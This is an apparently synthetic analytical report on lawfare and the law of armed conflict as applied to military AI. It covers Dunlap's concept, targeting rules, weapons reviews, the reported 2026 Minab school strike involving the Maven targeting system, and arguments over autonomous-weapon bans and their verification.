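# Lawfare and legal limits on military AI

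## What lawfare means and what Dunlap said about robotic weapons

Lawfare is the use or misuse of law to achieve an aim that might otherwise need military force. The word entered modern use when Charles Dunlap (2001), then a US Air Force colonel and lawyer, applied it in *Law and Military Interventions* to enemies who could not beat the United States in battle and turned to legal accusation instead. Writers have since stretched the word to cover conduct as different as parking a tank beside a mosque, pressing false charges against an army commander and cancelling the insurance on an arms shipment. In arguments about military AI, the idea comes up wherever someone fears that a legal limit will help an opponent. These fears concern the rules for choosing targets, proposals to ban certain weapons, and treaty talks and export controls between rival powers.

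Most of the relevant law is the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which consists of the treaties and customs that govern how armies fight. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 form its core. Two of its rules matter throughout this report. Distinction requires armies to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Even soldiers get proportionality wrong. Dunlap recalled a young targeting officer who worried, during the 1998 strikes on Iraq, that bombing a barracks at night would break the rule because the soldiers would be inside. But the rule counts only harm to civilians, and killing those soldiers was the purpose of the strike. An attack expected to cause heavy civilian losses can still be lawful if the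 target is valuable enough.

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action after a person activates it. A remotely piloted aircraft is not an autonomous weapon in this sense, because a crew on the ground picks the target and fires. The rules of distinction and proportionality bind the people who use either kind of weapon, and much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about whether a machine can do what those rules require.

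### Public support as the target

Dunlap wrote the paper for a conference that Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy held in Washington on 29 November 2001, eleven weeks after the September 11 attacks. Some American writers were already complaining that lawyers had taken over the 1999 air campaign in Kosovo. Dunlap thought lawyers belonged in the command post, and he was concerned instead with how the enemy used the law. He defined lawfare as a method of warfare in which "law is used as a means of realizing a military objective".

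The reasoning behind the definition comes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who held that victory depends on the combined energies of the people, the government and the military. Each side in a war therefore tries to separate these three on the other side. The United States does so by attacking the enemy's armed forces. An opponent too weak to attack American forces can try to weaken public support instead, because a democracy cannot keep fighting for long without it, and it may collapse if voters believe their side is fighting unfairly or inhumanely. So the opponent tries to make the United States appear to be breaking the law of armed conflict. It can also try to turn voters in allied countries against the war, which may deprive the Air Force of the bases and overflight rights it needs.

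Dunlap's main example is the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad. Coalition forces bombed it during the 1991 Gulf War because they believed it was a command post. Families of senior Iraqi officials were sheltering there, and pictures of their bodies were shown around the world. The pictures led coalition leaders to put Baghdad virtually off limits to bombing, which Iraq's air defences had failed to achieve.

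The Al Firdos example supports part of Dunlap's argument, because it shows that images of dead civilians can change a bombing campaign even when the attacker has, in Dunlap's own judgement, broken no law. But Iraq did not stage the event, and the coalition leaders Dunlap describes feared that their publics would see more such scenes. His account does not depend on anyone having made a legal claim. The case may be better evidence of how democracies react to civilian deaths than of the power of law. Dunlap also argued that enemies study such cases and then try to produce them, for instance by using human shields.

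### Two objections to banning weapon technologies

In the same paper, Dunlap attacks a different use of law, treaties that ban a whole class of weapon. His example is the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans antipersonnel landmines. The United States never joined it, and several European states have recently left.

Dunlap began by agreeing that landmines had killed and injured thousands of innocent people, but he blamed most of this harm on armies and militias that used them in ways an earlier agreement already prohibited. That agreement is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties. They make decisions by consensus, and the talks on autonomous weapons take place under the same treaty. The protocol bans the indiscriminate use of mines and requires armies to mark their minefields and clear them after the fighting. Dunlap asked how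 a stricter treaty would deter a party that is ready to ignore those duties. He suspected that the ban could even make matters worse, because it stops production of advanced mines that neutralise themselves after a time, so anyone determined to lay mines will lay crude ones that stay dangerous for years.

Dunlap also wrote that one must "reject out of hand" the idea that law is pointless because some people break it, a concession that people who repeat his argument often leave out. His objection is therefore the narrower one that *more* law adds little where existing law already forbids the harmful conduct and the offenders already ignore it. Whether that is true depends on how the added law works. Unlike a rule on careful use, a total ban largely stops production and trade, and it makes possession itself a violation, so nobody has to prove that a particular minefield was indiscriminate.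 Dunlap's question about deterrence does not address those effects.

The other objection is that negotiators write a ban with present uses in mind, and technology then creates uses they could not have considered, some of them humane. Dunlap imagined an attack on a plant that makes biological or chemical weapons. High explosive might scatter the contents into the air, but thousands of sophisticated landmines dropped around the site would make it unusable until friendly troops arrived. An air force could also use mines to close a runway and leave the airfield intact for the country's recovery after the war. He defended cluster munitions in a similar way, arguing that their small bomblets could destroy an anti-aircraft gun on top of a dam without bursting the dam. This argument is connected to lawfare, because an enemy who knows that the other side has given up cluster munitions has a reason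 to put guns on dams.

These are thought experiments, and Dunlap named no war in which such a use of mines had spared civilians. One of his supporting cases also weakens his argument. He cited a retired colonel, John Alexander, who complained that the negotiators of old treaties never thought of using chemical agents to incapacitate people instead of killing them, so the treaties block that use. But Dunlap himself pointed out that the negotiators of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention had considered it and deliberately banned riot-control agents as a method of warfare. The cruel uses of a technology would also be just as hard to foresee as the humane ones, so the unpredictability Dunlap relied on is a better reason for treaties that states can amend than for having no treaty.

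### The passage on robots

Near the end of this discussion, Dunlap spends five sentences on "unmanned and other robotic combat systems". In late 2001 that mostly meant remotely piloted aircraft, which the United States had just begun to arm. Dunlap noted that people feel more comfortable with somebody "in the loop" when a weapon fires, but he wrote that a weapon's effect should be judged by "the degree to which that effect honors LOAC and human rights" (LOAC is the military's abbreviation for the law of armed conflict), not by how the weapon produces it.

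By this standard, an autonomous weapon that spared civilians as reliably as a good human crew would be acceptable, whether a person or a machine had chosen the target. People who believe that only a human may decide to kill will reject the standard itself, and test results will not settle that disagreement. The standard is also hard to apply in practice, because a state must conduct a weapons review, its legal check of a new or modified weapon, before the weapon's effects in use are known. Reviewers have to predict how the weapon will behave in places where nobody has tried it.

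Dunlap's account of targeting is hard to reconcile with his standard. Earlier in the paper he described software that estimates civilian casualties, whose output might one day be used as evidence against a commander. He wrote that such tools are useful but cannot and should not replace the judgement of lawyers and commanders, because war is an art that nobody can reduce to "the sterile algorithms of electronic data processing". He had seen officers argue through long nights over how certain the intelligence was, how many civilians might be hurt and how critical the target was. If answering these questions takes human judgement, a machine could perhaps comply with the rule of distinction, for example against warships on an empty sea, and still be unfit to decide whether an attack on a city street is proportionate.

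Nine years later, in *Does Lawfare Need an Apologia?*, Dunlap (2010) objected to the word "drone" because it suggests a mindless, autonomous killer. He stressed that human beings pilot these aircraft and make every decision to use force in real time. This was a fair defence of the Predator, but it does not apply to autonomous weapons. Dunlap was also relying on the reassurance of a human in the loop, which he had dismissed in 2001.

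### From accusation to neutral term

In 2001 Dunlap mostly used "lawfare" as an accusation, writing of "cynical manipulation" and of a rule of law in danger of being hijacked. But he also recorded a harmless case in a footnote. During the war in Afghanistan, the US government bought the exclusive rights to commercial satellite pictures of the country, using a contract rather than force to keep them from the enemy.

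The idea in that footnote later became central. Dunlap (2009), in *Lawfare*, an article for the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, described lawfare as the strategy of "using—or misusing—law as a substitute for traditional ..." and told commanders to stop treating law as a villain. His leading example was the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, a crime that Americans had really committed and that he counted as the worst US military setback since September 11. In his 2010 essay he called the term "ideologically neutral" and said that he had always meant it that way, though the tone of the 2001 paper only partly supports this. The 2010 essay also added the example of Iraq's air force, which sanctions had deprived of so many new aircraft and spare parts that none of its planes flew against the 2003 invasion. Dunlap (2017), in *Lawfare 101*, settled on the meaning used in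 this report, which is the use of law to achieve what might otherwise require military force, and compared it to a weapon that people can use "for good or evil".

The best-known division of this neutral concept comes from *Lawfare: Law as a Weapon of War* (2016), by Orde Kittrie, a law professor and former State Department lawyer. One type, as Claire Finkelstein (2017) explains in a review titled *Lawfare*, is the instrumental use of legal tools. For example, in 2012 Britain wanted to stop a Russian ship from carrying helicopter gunships to the Syrian government but could not intercept it without risking a wider war. British officials persuaded the ship's insurer, the Standard Club, to cancel its cover, and the ship turned back.

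Kittrie's other type is "compliance-leverage disparity", in which one side gains from "the greater influence that law and its processes exerts over an adversary", a phrase of his that Freya Irani quotes in *‘Lawfare’, US military discourse, and the colonial constitution of law and war* (2017). Fighters who shelter in a hospital, for example, benefit because their enemy respects hospitals more than they do. In *Lawfare* (2017), another review of the book, Williams and Livingston report that Kittrie also includes China's practice of joining nonproliferation treaties that restrict its rivals while proxies pass nuclear technology to its allies. Such leverage is possible because of a compliance asymmetry, in which one side obeys a legal limit and its opponent does not, or faces lighter consequences for breaking it.

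Finkelstein thinks that Kittrie's wide and neutral definition goes too far when it includes the Palestinian Authority's campaign for recognition as a state. If every legal step in the national interest is lawfare, then so is ordinary diplomacy, and she would reserve the word for legal means that replace military measures or serve military goals. An article on the website Lawfare also criticizes the term, because it assumes a society permanently at war, and prefers "legal statecraft" for peacetime efforts on problems such as pandemics and climate change.

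### The dispute over the word

Other critics object more to how people use the term than to its breadth. Werner (2010) observed that people often apply it to those who bring legal claims against a state over national security. David Luban (2011), in *Carl Schmitt and the Critique of Lawfare*, argued that the hostile use of the label is as political as the conduct it condemns. Those who use it this way attack the motives of humanitarian lawyers without answering their arguments. They also undermine their own position, because anyone who treats legal argument as a mere weapon has no basis for saying that the enemy has got the law wrong.

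Irani disputes the claim that "lawfare" is a neutral term. Irani examines writings by US military and government lawyers and finds that when non-Western parties invoke the laws of war against American or Israeli policy, these lawyers treat the claim as a tool of war rather than as law. Irani traces this habit to colonial ideas about peoples supposedly unfit for law. The habit continued after the definition was made neutral. These lawyers still describe a Western state's use of law as a "weapon" as a bloodless substitute for force, but describe its opponents' use of law as inflicting violence.

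Dunlap accepted much of this. In the 2010 essay he shared the worry that pundits would brand anyone who goes to court over national security as a friend of terrorists, which he called wholly unfair to the great majority of litigants. But he thought critics of the concept were blaming the word for the tactics it described. Insurgents in Colombia had forced peasants to bring false charges against capable officers, and soldiers needed a short word for such tactics. He added that a law does not become bad because bad people sometimes shelter behind it. This reply is sound as far as it goes, but the same essay shows how easily the label can be applied too broadly. Dunlap wrote that legal criticism of strikes by remotely piloted aircraft feeds the perception of "an abusive form of lawfare", with a UN expert's report as his chief example. A few pages later he granted that the expert presumably had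 no wish to help America's enemies.

In *Illustrating Illegitimate Lawfare* (2010), Michael Newton argued that lawfare is illegitimate when it obscures the correct state of the law or erodes the good faith with which armies apply it. He insisted that going to court to uphold a binding rule is different, even when the litigant is an adversary and the case is slow and expensive. This distinction is difficult to apply because the two sides usually disagree about what the correct state of the law is. In *What are the Limits on Lawfare?* (2019), Craig Martin warned that it is dangerous to urge states to practise lawfare before anyone has worked out principled limits on it.

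Without such limits, a reader can test an accusation of lawfare by asking who is invoking the law, for what aim, and whether the legal claim is sound. On 23 April 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the Serbian state broadcaster in Belgrade, killing 16 people. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that was not a party to the war, argued that the station had made no direct contribution to the Serbian military effort. Reviewers at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted NATO's later explanation that the station also carried military communications. They indicated that the attack would probably have been unlawful otherwise, because silencing propaganda does not offer the concrete and direct military advantage that the law requires. This startled Dunlap, who had argued from Clausewitz that public support wins wars and therefore considered a station that sustains it a military target.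 His objection deserves a legal answer, but it gives no reason to call the Human Rights Watch claim lawfare, since the group was not seeking a military advantage and the reviewers agreed with much of what it argued.

A legal objection can be lawfare and still be correct. A rival power might claim that an American autonomous weapon cannot tell farmers from fighters, and do so only to delay the American programme. That would be lawfare by most of the definitions above. But if trials then showed that the weapon could not tell them apart, using it among farmers would still violate the rule of distinction.

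## Exploiting the rules of targeting against AI-assisted forces

Using human shields is the plainest form of battlefield lawfare, because the defender relies on the attacker's respect for the law to protect a weapon. If an army puts a rocket launcher in a schoolyard, the attacker may hold fire and the launcher survives. If the attacker strikes anyway and children die, the defender can publish the pictures, call the strike a crime and hope that voters in the attacker's country turn against the war. Dunlap described both benefits in 2001, citing press reports that the Taliban had placed a tank and two anti-aircraft guns under trees in front of an office of the aid agency CARE. The tactic works only where there is a compliance asymmetry, meaning that the attacker follows the law more closely than the defender does.

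Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids parties to a conflict from using the presence or movement of civilians to shield military objectives from attack. If a party does so anyway, Article 51(8) says the attacker still owes the civilians every legal duty, including the duty to take precautions such as checking the target. A launcher placed among civilians remains a lawful target, but the attacker must still count those civilians when judging proportionality. Article 51(8) leaves defenders with an incentive to use civilians as shields, but without it, hostages would lose their protection because of their captors' crime.

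Dunlap would have removed that protection from people who volunteer as shields. He argued that Serb civilians who occupied bridges in Belgrade in 1999 to deter NATO bombing became part of the bridges' defences, so NATO could lawfully attack them along with the bridges. He admitted this was debatable. People standing on a bridge cannot physically stop a bomb and only make the attack harder to justify. The argument would also be hard to apply with software, since an aerial image of a crowd gives little sign of who came freely.

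### A fixed limit on civilian deaths

AI can make an attacker's restraint more predictable, and an enemy can exploit this. In an invented example, an air force's targeting system never strikes when it estimates more than five civilian deaths. The enemy learns of the limit from a captured manual, or by noticing over several weeks which launchers survive, and then keeps six civilians beside each launcher. With 120 captives it can protect twenty launchers, including one that is about to fire on a crowded city.

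The same limit would also let the air force kill five civilians to destroy one parked supply truck, which could easily be excessive. Proportionality sets no fixed number because the military advantage differs between a truck and a launcher, or between a launcher today and the same launcher after a ceasefire. Dunlap met military people who believed that a forecast of high civilian casualties made an attack unlawful in itself, a belief he called "simply wrong". Software with a fixed limit would repeat this mistake, because the casualty forecast alone could rule out an attack.

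A commander who judges each case is harder to exploit, because the enemy cannot know how many captives will be enough to prevent a strike. But this judgement is also harder to audit. An investigator can check a limit of five by arithmetic. Two competent commanders, however, may decide differently on the same facts, so the investigator has to reconstruct what each knew and how much the target mattered that day. An air force could compromise by referring any case above the limit to a more senior officer rather than forbidding the strike. The enemy would then gain a delay instead of immunity, though the delay may be enough for the crew of a mobile launcher to get away.

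Engineers are looking at another way to vary the machine's behaviour. *The Law and LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems), written by the US Army lawyer Bryan Jack and published by West Point's Lieber Institute, describes a discussion among lawyers and technical experts at a May 2025 symposium on the future of warfare. One expert reported studies of a "dial" that would let commanders trade false positives, in which the software mistakes something harmless for a target, against false negatives, in which it misses a real one. A commander could set the dial more cautiously in a town than in open desert, which would make the system's restraint harder to predict. But to judge whether an attack is proportionate, the commander would need to know roughly how often the system errs at each setting. None of the technical experts at the symposium would say what accuracy to expect, even ten to fifteen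 years from now.

Jack concludes that existing law can govern such imperfect weapons and that any restriction to purely military objects should be a software option rather than a legal requirement. The enemy then wouldn't know whether the restriction was in force. But civilians' safety would depend on the settings each commander chooses, and nobody can yet supply the error rates needed to make that choice.

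### Tyres on tanks and the weapons review

The symposium also discussed how an enemy might deceive the software. In the scenario, enemy troops put tyres on their tanks, and the attacker's sensors no longer recognised the tanks as military objectives. Camouflage is a lawful ruse of war, so the enemy is not abusing any rule. The attacker faces the legal difficulty, because it must retrain its software, perhaps within hours, and may need a new weapons review before using it.

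Two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, set out this dilemma in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges its parties to review new weapons. The United States is not a party, but its own policy requires a review of every new or modified weapon. The reviewing lawyers ask whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether it falls into a prohibited category. They may also recommend restrictions on its use. If soldiers then modify the weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects, the original legal opinion lapses and the Army's National Security Law Division must review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough think that this one office cannot keep up with a war like the one in Ukraine, where each side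 responds to the other's innovations almost at once.

It is unclear whether retraining the software to recognise tanks covered in tyres is a "substantial" change. The weapon is still intended for use against tanks, but its effects may change, because software that has learned to fire at large shapes covered in tyres might also fire at a lorry carrying tyres. An enemy could exploit this by making its tanks look a little more like farm machinery each time, so that every correction raises the risk to real farmers. The review is therefore most useful when an enemy keeps changing its disguises, which is also when waiting for it would put the troops in most danger.

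McKee and Colclough propose three remedies. Legal advisers in the field could do a preliminary review and send it up for final approval later. Headquarters could review the basic system once and let lawyers in the theatre of war check modifications, under a stricter definition of what counts as substantial. Or the Army could keep the central office but give it a fast-track board, with AI helping to sort requests. The second looks the most promising, because headquarters could decide in calmer conditions which updates are safe to make quickly. Under the first, the reviewing lawyer would also advise the unit waiting for the update. All three would speed up the legal decision, but none would produce the test results lawyers also need to see how the updated software treats civilian objects.

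### Machine records as evidence

Dunlap warned that computerised damage estimates could become evidence. A commander who goes ahead with an attack after a program has forecast unnecessary civilian deaths, he wrote, "may some day be called to account". He advised commanders to record their reasons at the time, with a lawyer's help, even when the main reason was an instinct developed over years of experience.

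Present AI systems could leave a much fuller record than the programs Dunlap knew. A targeting platform can log the data behind a recommendation, the warnings on the screen, who approved the target and how long the approval took. Such logs would make case-by-case judgement easier to audit, but they could also discourage it, because an officer who overrides the machine has to explain why, while agreeing with it seems to need no explanation. If officers always agree, their behaviour becomes as predictable as the software's, and an enemy can exploit it in the same way.

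Dunlap considered only the commander who overrides the computer, but a log could equally incriminate one who approved a bad recommendation after a glance or dismissed a warning. In practice the attacker's government holds these logs, so outsiders can use them only if that government releases them or somebody leaks them.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them schoolchildren, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

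US forces chose targets that day with the help of the Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence and recommends targets and was built by the American software company Palantir. People approve the targets and fire the missiles, so Maven is not an autonomous weapon. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the fullest account of what went wrong, which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review gave to Bloomberg. US databases still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Yet a wall apparently separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google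 Maps.

Staff fed the old record into Maven, which recommended the site as a target for the first day. According to the officials, some users expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. The platform had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left little time for extra checks. The Central Command team responsible for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site before the launch. Dunlap had thought that hurried strikes on moving targets carried the greatest risk of unintended harm, because planners have more time to study a fixed target. The school was a fixed target, but the pace of the campaign took away most of that extra time.

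Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike it added features that re-check the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that the earlier version lacked a useful safeguard, though it does not show that the software malfunctioned.

Reports differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest, whereas The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

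Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff repeatedly ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. This is hard to reconcile with the account that users trusted the software to warn them and received no warning, unless the two accounts concern different tools or different people. The difference matters legally because misplaced trust in the software would point towards negligence, while ignored alerts would support the more serious finding of a UN fact-finding mission. The mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, writing that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian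 object and acted recklessly. The platform's logs might show whether staff ignored the alerts, but the Pentagon has not released them.

The Pentagon also has not published the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, and an official told Egypt Independent that the later delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years. US lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) described a plan to withhold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November. They were still secret on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

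### Exploitation and accountability

On the available evidence, Minab was not a case of human shields. Shielding works only if the attacker knows that civilians are present, and officials say the planners had listed the target as a military site. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN mission concluded the school building itself was the intended point of impact, so the nearby base does not explain the deaths either.

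Iran has used the deaths against the United States and Israel. *How US-Israeli war machine used AI and flawed intelligence* (2026), published in September by the state broadcaster PressTV, blamed outdated intelligence and inadequate human oversight of AI-driven targeting. In late November, Iran's UN ambassador told the Security Council that the two countries had turned AI into an instrument of aggression. As a government at war, Iran has an obvious interest in making such claims, and it has little standing as a defender of the law, since the same UN mission accused it of crimes against humanity against its own people. By most definitions, its campaign is lawfare. However, PressTV's account of the central facts of Minab resembles what American officials told reporters.

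Others asked for answers without any military aim. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that reliance on outdated intelligence showed a failure in the specific legal duty to take all feasible precautions. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon what part Maven had played. Calling these demands lawfare because Iran benefits from them would be the misuse of the word that Luban criticised. The White House's reply to the UN mission came close to this. A spokesperson accused the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because the Council was biased. Neither response, as reported, addressed the evidence about the school.

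Iran's military benefit is also doubtful. After the bombing of the Al Firdos bunker in 1991, coalition leaders put most of Baghdad off limits, but after Minab the campaign went on, and the number of targets struck reached 13,000 within a month. American support for the war has since fallen sharply, but the war has also continued without a clear victory, and O'Connor cites no evidence that isolates the effect of the school strike.

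In 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons, and at first it was reluctant to disclose the intelligence behind the strike. Many countries, including some of its strongest allies, questioned whether the attack was legitimate. Dunlap's 2001 paper concludes that the United States must be ready to prove its case in public, a lesson that bears on the Pentagon's silence about Minab. Publishing the Minab findings would give Iran's diplomats fresh material, but Iran already has the leaked version, and the Pentagon has not officially corrected it or said what it has changed.

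## The argument that limits bind only those who obey them

A defender who uses human shields exploits a compliance asymmetry on the battlefield. Many opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons fear a similar asymmetry between whole states, in which the ban disarms only the governments that keep their promises. Their argument has four premises:

1. Rival states will refuse to sign a ban, or will sign it and cheat.
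2. Other states will struggle to detect the cheating, because autonomy lies mostly in software.
3. Autonomous weapons give their owner a decisive military advantage.
4. Law-abiding states will keep to the ban even while their rivals ignore it.

If all four premises are true, a ban harms only law-abiding states. People who make the argument rarely state the last premise, but the conclusion depends on it, because a state that leaves the treaty once a rival cheats is worse off only until it notices the cheating and catches up. The argument also goes further than Dunlap's doubt about the landmine ban, which was that a stricter rule would not deter people who already ignored a weaker one.

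### Who has made the argument

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, opposed a global ban in its *Final Report* (2021), partly because it thought commitments from Russia or China would probably be empty. But the commission also urged the US government to develop ways of verifying future agreements on military AI, so it presumably thought cheating could someday be detected.

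In March 2023 a State Department spokesman said it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding instrument. The reporter of Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* wrote that the United States feared hobbling the countries "that actually comply", but the spokesman's own reason was that governments still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was.

In *Risking a New Blitzkrieg*, Isaiah Klassen (2023) compares a ban on autonomous weapons with the disarmament of Germany after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles denied Germany tanks, submarines and an air force, yet German tanks and aircraft overran Poland in 1939. Klassen expects China to treat the ban as Germany treated Versailles, so only law-abiding nations such as the United States and Britain would comply.

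The analogy is weak because Versailles bound Germany alone, as Klassen acknowledges, whereas the proposed ban would bind every party. Britain and France were free to build as many tanks as they liked, and France had at least as many as Germany in 1940, so obedience to the treaty cannot explain France's defeat. Klassen cites historians who blame the treaty's failure on the victors' lack of political will to enforce it. Detecting violations was not the main problem, since an Allied commission had the power to inspect German disarmament in the 1920s and Hitler announced his air force in 1935.

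American officials were still making the argument in 2026. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani of the Lieber Institute, reports that US delegates at the CCW talks warned that fixed standards of human control could weaken US forces against "adversaries who face no such constraints". In June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which accuses competitors of using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some senior defence leaders have said the United States may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

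US delegates also claim that existing law is enough, because the rules of distinction and proportionality already demand human judgement. This claim does not depend on whether rivals would cheat, so even perfect inspections would not address it. It is also in tension with the argument that limits bind only those who obey them. If a new treaty only repeated what the law of armed conflict already requires, a law-abiding state would lose nothing by signing it. To hold both claims, the United States has to argue that new rules would forbid weapons that are lawful and useful today, and its delegates do argue this about fixed standards of control.

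### The A Coruña summit and the prisoner's dilemma

On 4 and 5 February 2026, 85 states attended the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. It produced a declaration of 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and robust testing. The declaration had 35 signatories according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), and 40 by late February according to RSIS's commentary *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). A later list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) names 45. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it. Both had been among the more than 50 states that endorsed the first summit's text in 2023, and the United States was among the more than 60 that endorsed the second in 2024.

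Their official reasons are unclear. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate, and Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises a fuller explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for the Communist Party newspaper Beijing Daily. Jin thought that Washington wanted to protect its technological lead and its freedom to deploy military AI, and that Beijing distrusted vague phrases such as "responsible use" and feared rules that would lock in a Western advantage while China was catching up. Jin's account is probably more reliable on China's motives than on America's.

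Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma": they wanted responsible limits but did not want to tie their own hands against adversaries. Jin used the same term, and added that each side worries the other will break its commitments because military secrecy makes them so hard to verify. With illustrative numbers, the payoffs to one state look like this:

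| | Rival complies | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State complies** | 3 | 1 |
| **State builds** | 4 | 2 |

Each state scores one point more by building, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build and get 2 points each, although they would prefer the 3 they would each get from mutual restraint.

The threat of a response can change this. Suppose that, with probability *p*, the other state detects a breach and matches it by building too. Cheating on a state that has complied then yields 2 with probability *p* and 4 otherwise, which averages 4 − 2*p*. Compliance yields 3, so it is the better choice when *p* is greater than one half.

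This probability covers both detecting a breach and acting on it. If inspectors catch 80% of breaches and the injured state responds to 60% of those, *p* is 0.48 and cheating is still slightly better than complying. Under Versailles, the Allies knew about German rearmament by the mid-1930s and did little to stop it. False alarms raise the value of *p* needed to deter cheating. If a state that complies still runs a risk *q* of a wrongful accusation that sets off building on both sides, compliance is worth only 3 − *q*, and *p* must exceed (1 + *q*)/2, which is 0.6 when *q* is 0.2. The calculation also assumes an immediate response, but a cheating state with a lead of several years would get the higher payoff until its rival caught up.

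The table also assumes that the weapons work. If a weapon's failures, such as killing its owner's troops, reduce the owner's payoff by more than one point, complying becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, even with no chance of detection. Armies have already had this problem with simpler systems. Patriot air defence batteries have an automatic mode in which the computer picks targets and fires, and Breaking Defense mentions a 2003 incident involving friendly pilots.

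The dilemma explains less about A Coruña than Brekelmans's remark suggests. The declaration created no legal duties, so a state could endorse it without limiting its military much. Ukraine is on the Spanish list even though it is at war with Russia.

### Detecting a breach in software

Nobody knows whether *p* could exceed one half for a ban on autonomous weapons. Klassen points out that landmines are easy to spot, whereas there is no "AI-sniffing dog" to tell inspectors whether a robot complies. A software update could allow a drone that needed an operator to choose its target to choose for itself, and inspectors who examined its airframe, sensors and warhead would find no difference. Much of the technology is also civilian, so a thorough inspectorate would have to look inside companies such as Amazon and Alibaba.

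Inspectors could instead check how a state had used its weapons. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed that armies record each engagement, including the operator's decision to fire, and preserve a cryptographic fingerprint that identifies the file without revealing its contents. If a suspicious strike later led to an inquiry, the state would have to produce the file, and inspectors could detect any alteration by checking it against the fingerprint. The method would not expose records that were false from the start, strikes that the army never logged, or autonomous software that a state was saving for a major war.

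The fear of secret cheating has good historical grounds. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and then expanded a huge secret weapons programme, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas documented in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). The United States had already renounced such weapons and kept to its decision. Yet the programme gave the Soviet Union no known advantage in any war, so the case supports the premises about cheating and detection but does not show that a cheat gains a decisive lead.

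Klassen also weakens the claim of a decisive advantage. Klassen argues that no leader would hand a military over to a machine without keeping a way to regain control, so human control is in that sense "a foregone conclusion". If so, a treaty requiring such control would put law-abiding states at little disadvantage. But a government can keep control of its army as a whole and still field weapons that choose individual targets, and most treaty proposals are about those choices.

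### Reciprocity in twentieth-century wars

In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), James Morrow examined whether a state's compliance with the law of armed conflict depends on its enemy's. He paired the opponents in the twentieth century's interstate wars and rated how well each side had followed the rules on separate issues, including prisoners of war, chemical weapons, aerial bombing and the treatment of civilians. He tested statistically whether one side's record predicted the other's, and whether ratifying the relevant treaty or being a democracy made a difference.

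Each side's conduct tended to follow its opponent's, most closely when both had ratified the treaty. Democracies that had ratified complied better than those that had not, but ratification made no comparable difference to autocracies. Reciprocity was also stronger for conduct that governments control centrally, such as the use of chemical weapons, than for conduct where individual soldiers can break the rules, such as the treatment of civilians.

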